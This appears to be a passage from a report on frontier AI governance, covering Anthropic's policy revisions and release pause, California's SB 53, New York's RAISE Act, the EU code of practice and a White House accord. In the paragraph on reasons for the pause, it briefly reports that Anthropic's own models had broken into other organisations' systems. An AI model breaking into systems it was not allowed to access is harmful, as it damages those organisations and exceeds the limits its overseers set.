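Version 3.2, on 29 April, went further by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained in March that independent review applied only under narrow conditions. Their criticism may have contributed to the change, although Anthropic did not mention it. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show that version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

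On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says the company planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

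Anthropic paused nine months after it gave up its promise to do so. The pause shows that a company can act without a binding pledge, but it does not replace one, because Anthropic chose when to start the pause and can choose when to end it. Outsiders have no written condition to check either decision against.

Outside pressure is one possible reason for the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Other possible reasons are the Hugging Face incident, which had raised concern about the whole industry, and the fact that Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

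Anthropic's shares, which had started trading only 11 days earlier, rose on the news, so investors did not punish the company that day for slowing down. But one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause.

### What the laws took over

Legislators had several years of company documents to draw on, and the laws resemble them. The table compares two sets of rules.

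| Voluntary practice | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Signatories write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Large developers must publish one and comply with it |
| Danger thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | A description of how the company sets and assesses its thresholds |
| System card | A model report for the AI Office | A public report when a new frontier model is released |
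| Stopping when risk is too high | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | No general duty to stop |

SB 53 also made internal reporting channels a legal requirement, and it requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act covers much of the same ground. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California's law allows 15 days in most cases. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

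Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits are harder for a law to adopt from existing practice, because few developers had promised a full check of their compliance and even fewer had completed one. Evidence from ISO 14001 suggests outside checks can help even when penalties are mild. How much the audits help will depend largely on whether auditors may judge the quality of a company's tests or only confirm that it ran them.

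#### A law that enforces a company's own promises

California enforces safety promises that each company writes for itself. If a developer's framework commits it to pause, breaking that commitment could lead to a fine. If the framework commits it only to consider pausing, the state has much less to enforce. The law therefore makes companies more likely to keep their existing promises, but also gives them a reason to promise less.

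Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law might have contributed to the weaker wording. Anthropic did not give the law as a reason, and competition explains the change at least as well. The company covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI does the same in its Frontier Governance Framework. With two documents, a company can be more ambitious in the voluntary one, but readers need to know which promises the state can enforce. It is unclear whether a court would hold a company to the voluntary one.

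The European code comes closer to preserving the old pause pledges. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own acceptance criteria, so the rule's strictness depends on those criteria and on the AI Office's willingness to challenge them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

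### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

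The accord and SB 53 both rely on companies to manage their own risks, but under SB 53 the public can read a company's framework and the state can fine the company for breaking its promises. A signatory of the accord that appointed a weak auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

Two of the six signatories have since taken steps that resemble the accord's terms. OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessors in November and linked it to the accord. Anthropic went beyond the accord with its pause and its call for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

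Neither company's steps can be credited to the accord alone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to accept embedded evaluators more than two weeks before signing it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable steps under the accord by the end of November. Two months is a short time to appoint an auditor, so this does not yet suggest that they have ignored the accord.

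### Does voluntary adoption bring law closer?

Anthropic hoped from the start that safety policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it says their principles helped to shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for all three.

A legislator who wants to require a safety framework can point to companies that already have one, which makes it harder for the industry to argue that the requirement can't be met. Those companies also have less reason to oppose the law, and may want their rivals to bear the same costs.

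The opposite view is that voluntary promises make a law seem less urgent. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) model companies that voluntarily clean up just enough that their opponents no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for a stricter law. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where the threat of regulation was greater. That fits the model, although those states may also have put other pressure on polluters.

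Congress passed no law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks between 2023, when AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and 2026, when they signed the accord there. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that discussions of AI safety had not yet gained traction at the federal level. Axios, reporting on the 2026 index, suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. But the president's opposition to AI rules could be enough to explain the lack of a federal law, even if the companies' promises played no part.

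The two views are compatible. Voluntary practice clearly influenced what the laws in California and Europe contain, and it may also have delayed them. The delay is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe when those governments would have acted if companies had promised nothing.

A federal law could also weaken the states' requirements. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay proposes five minimum elements for legislation and opposes broad pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a weaker standard, a company could legally stop publishing its framework and again choose which of its practices to keep.
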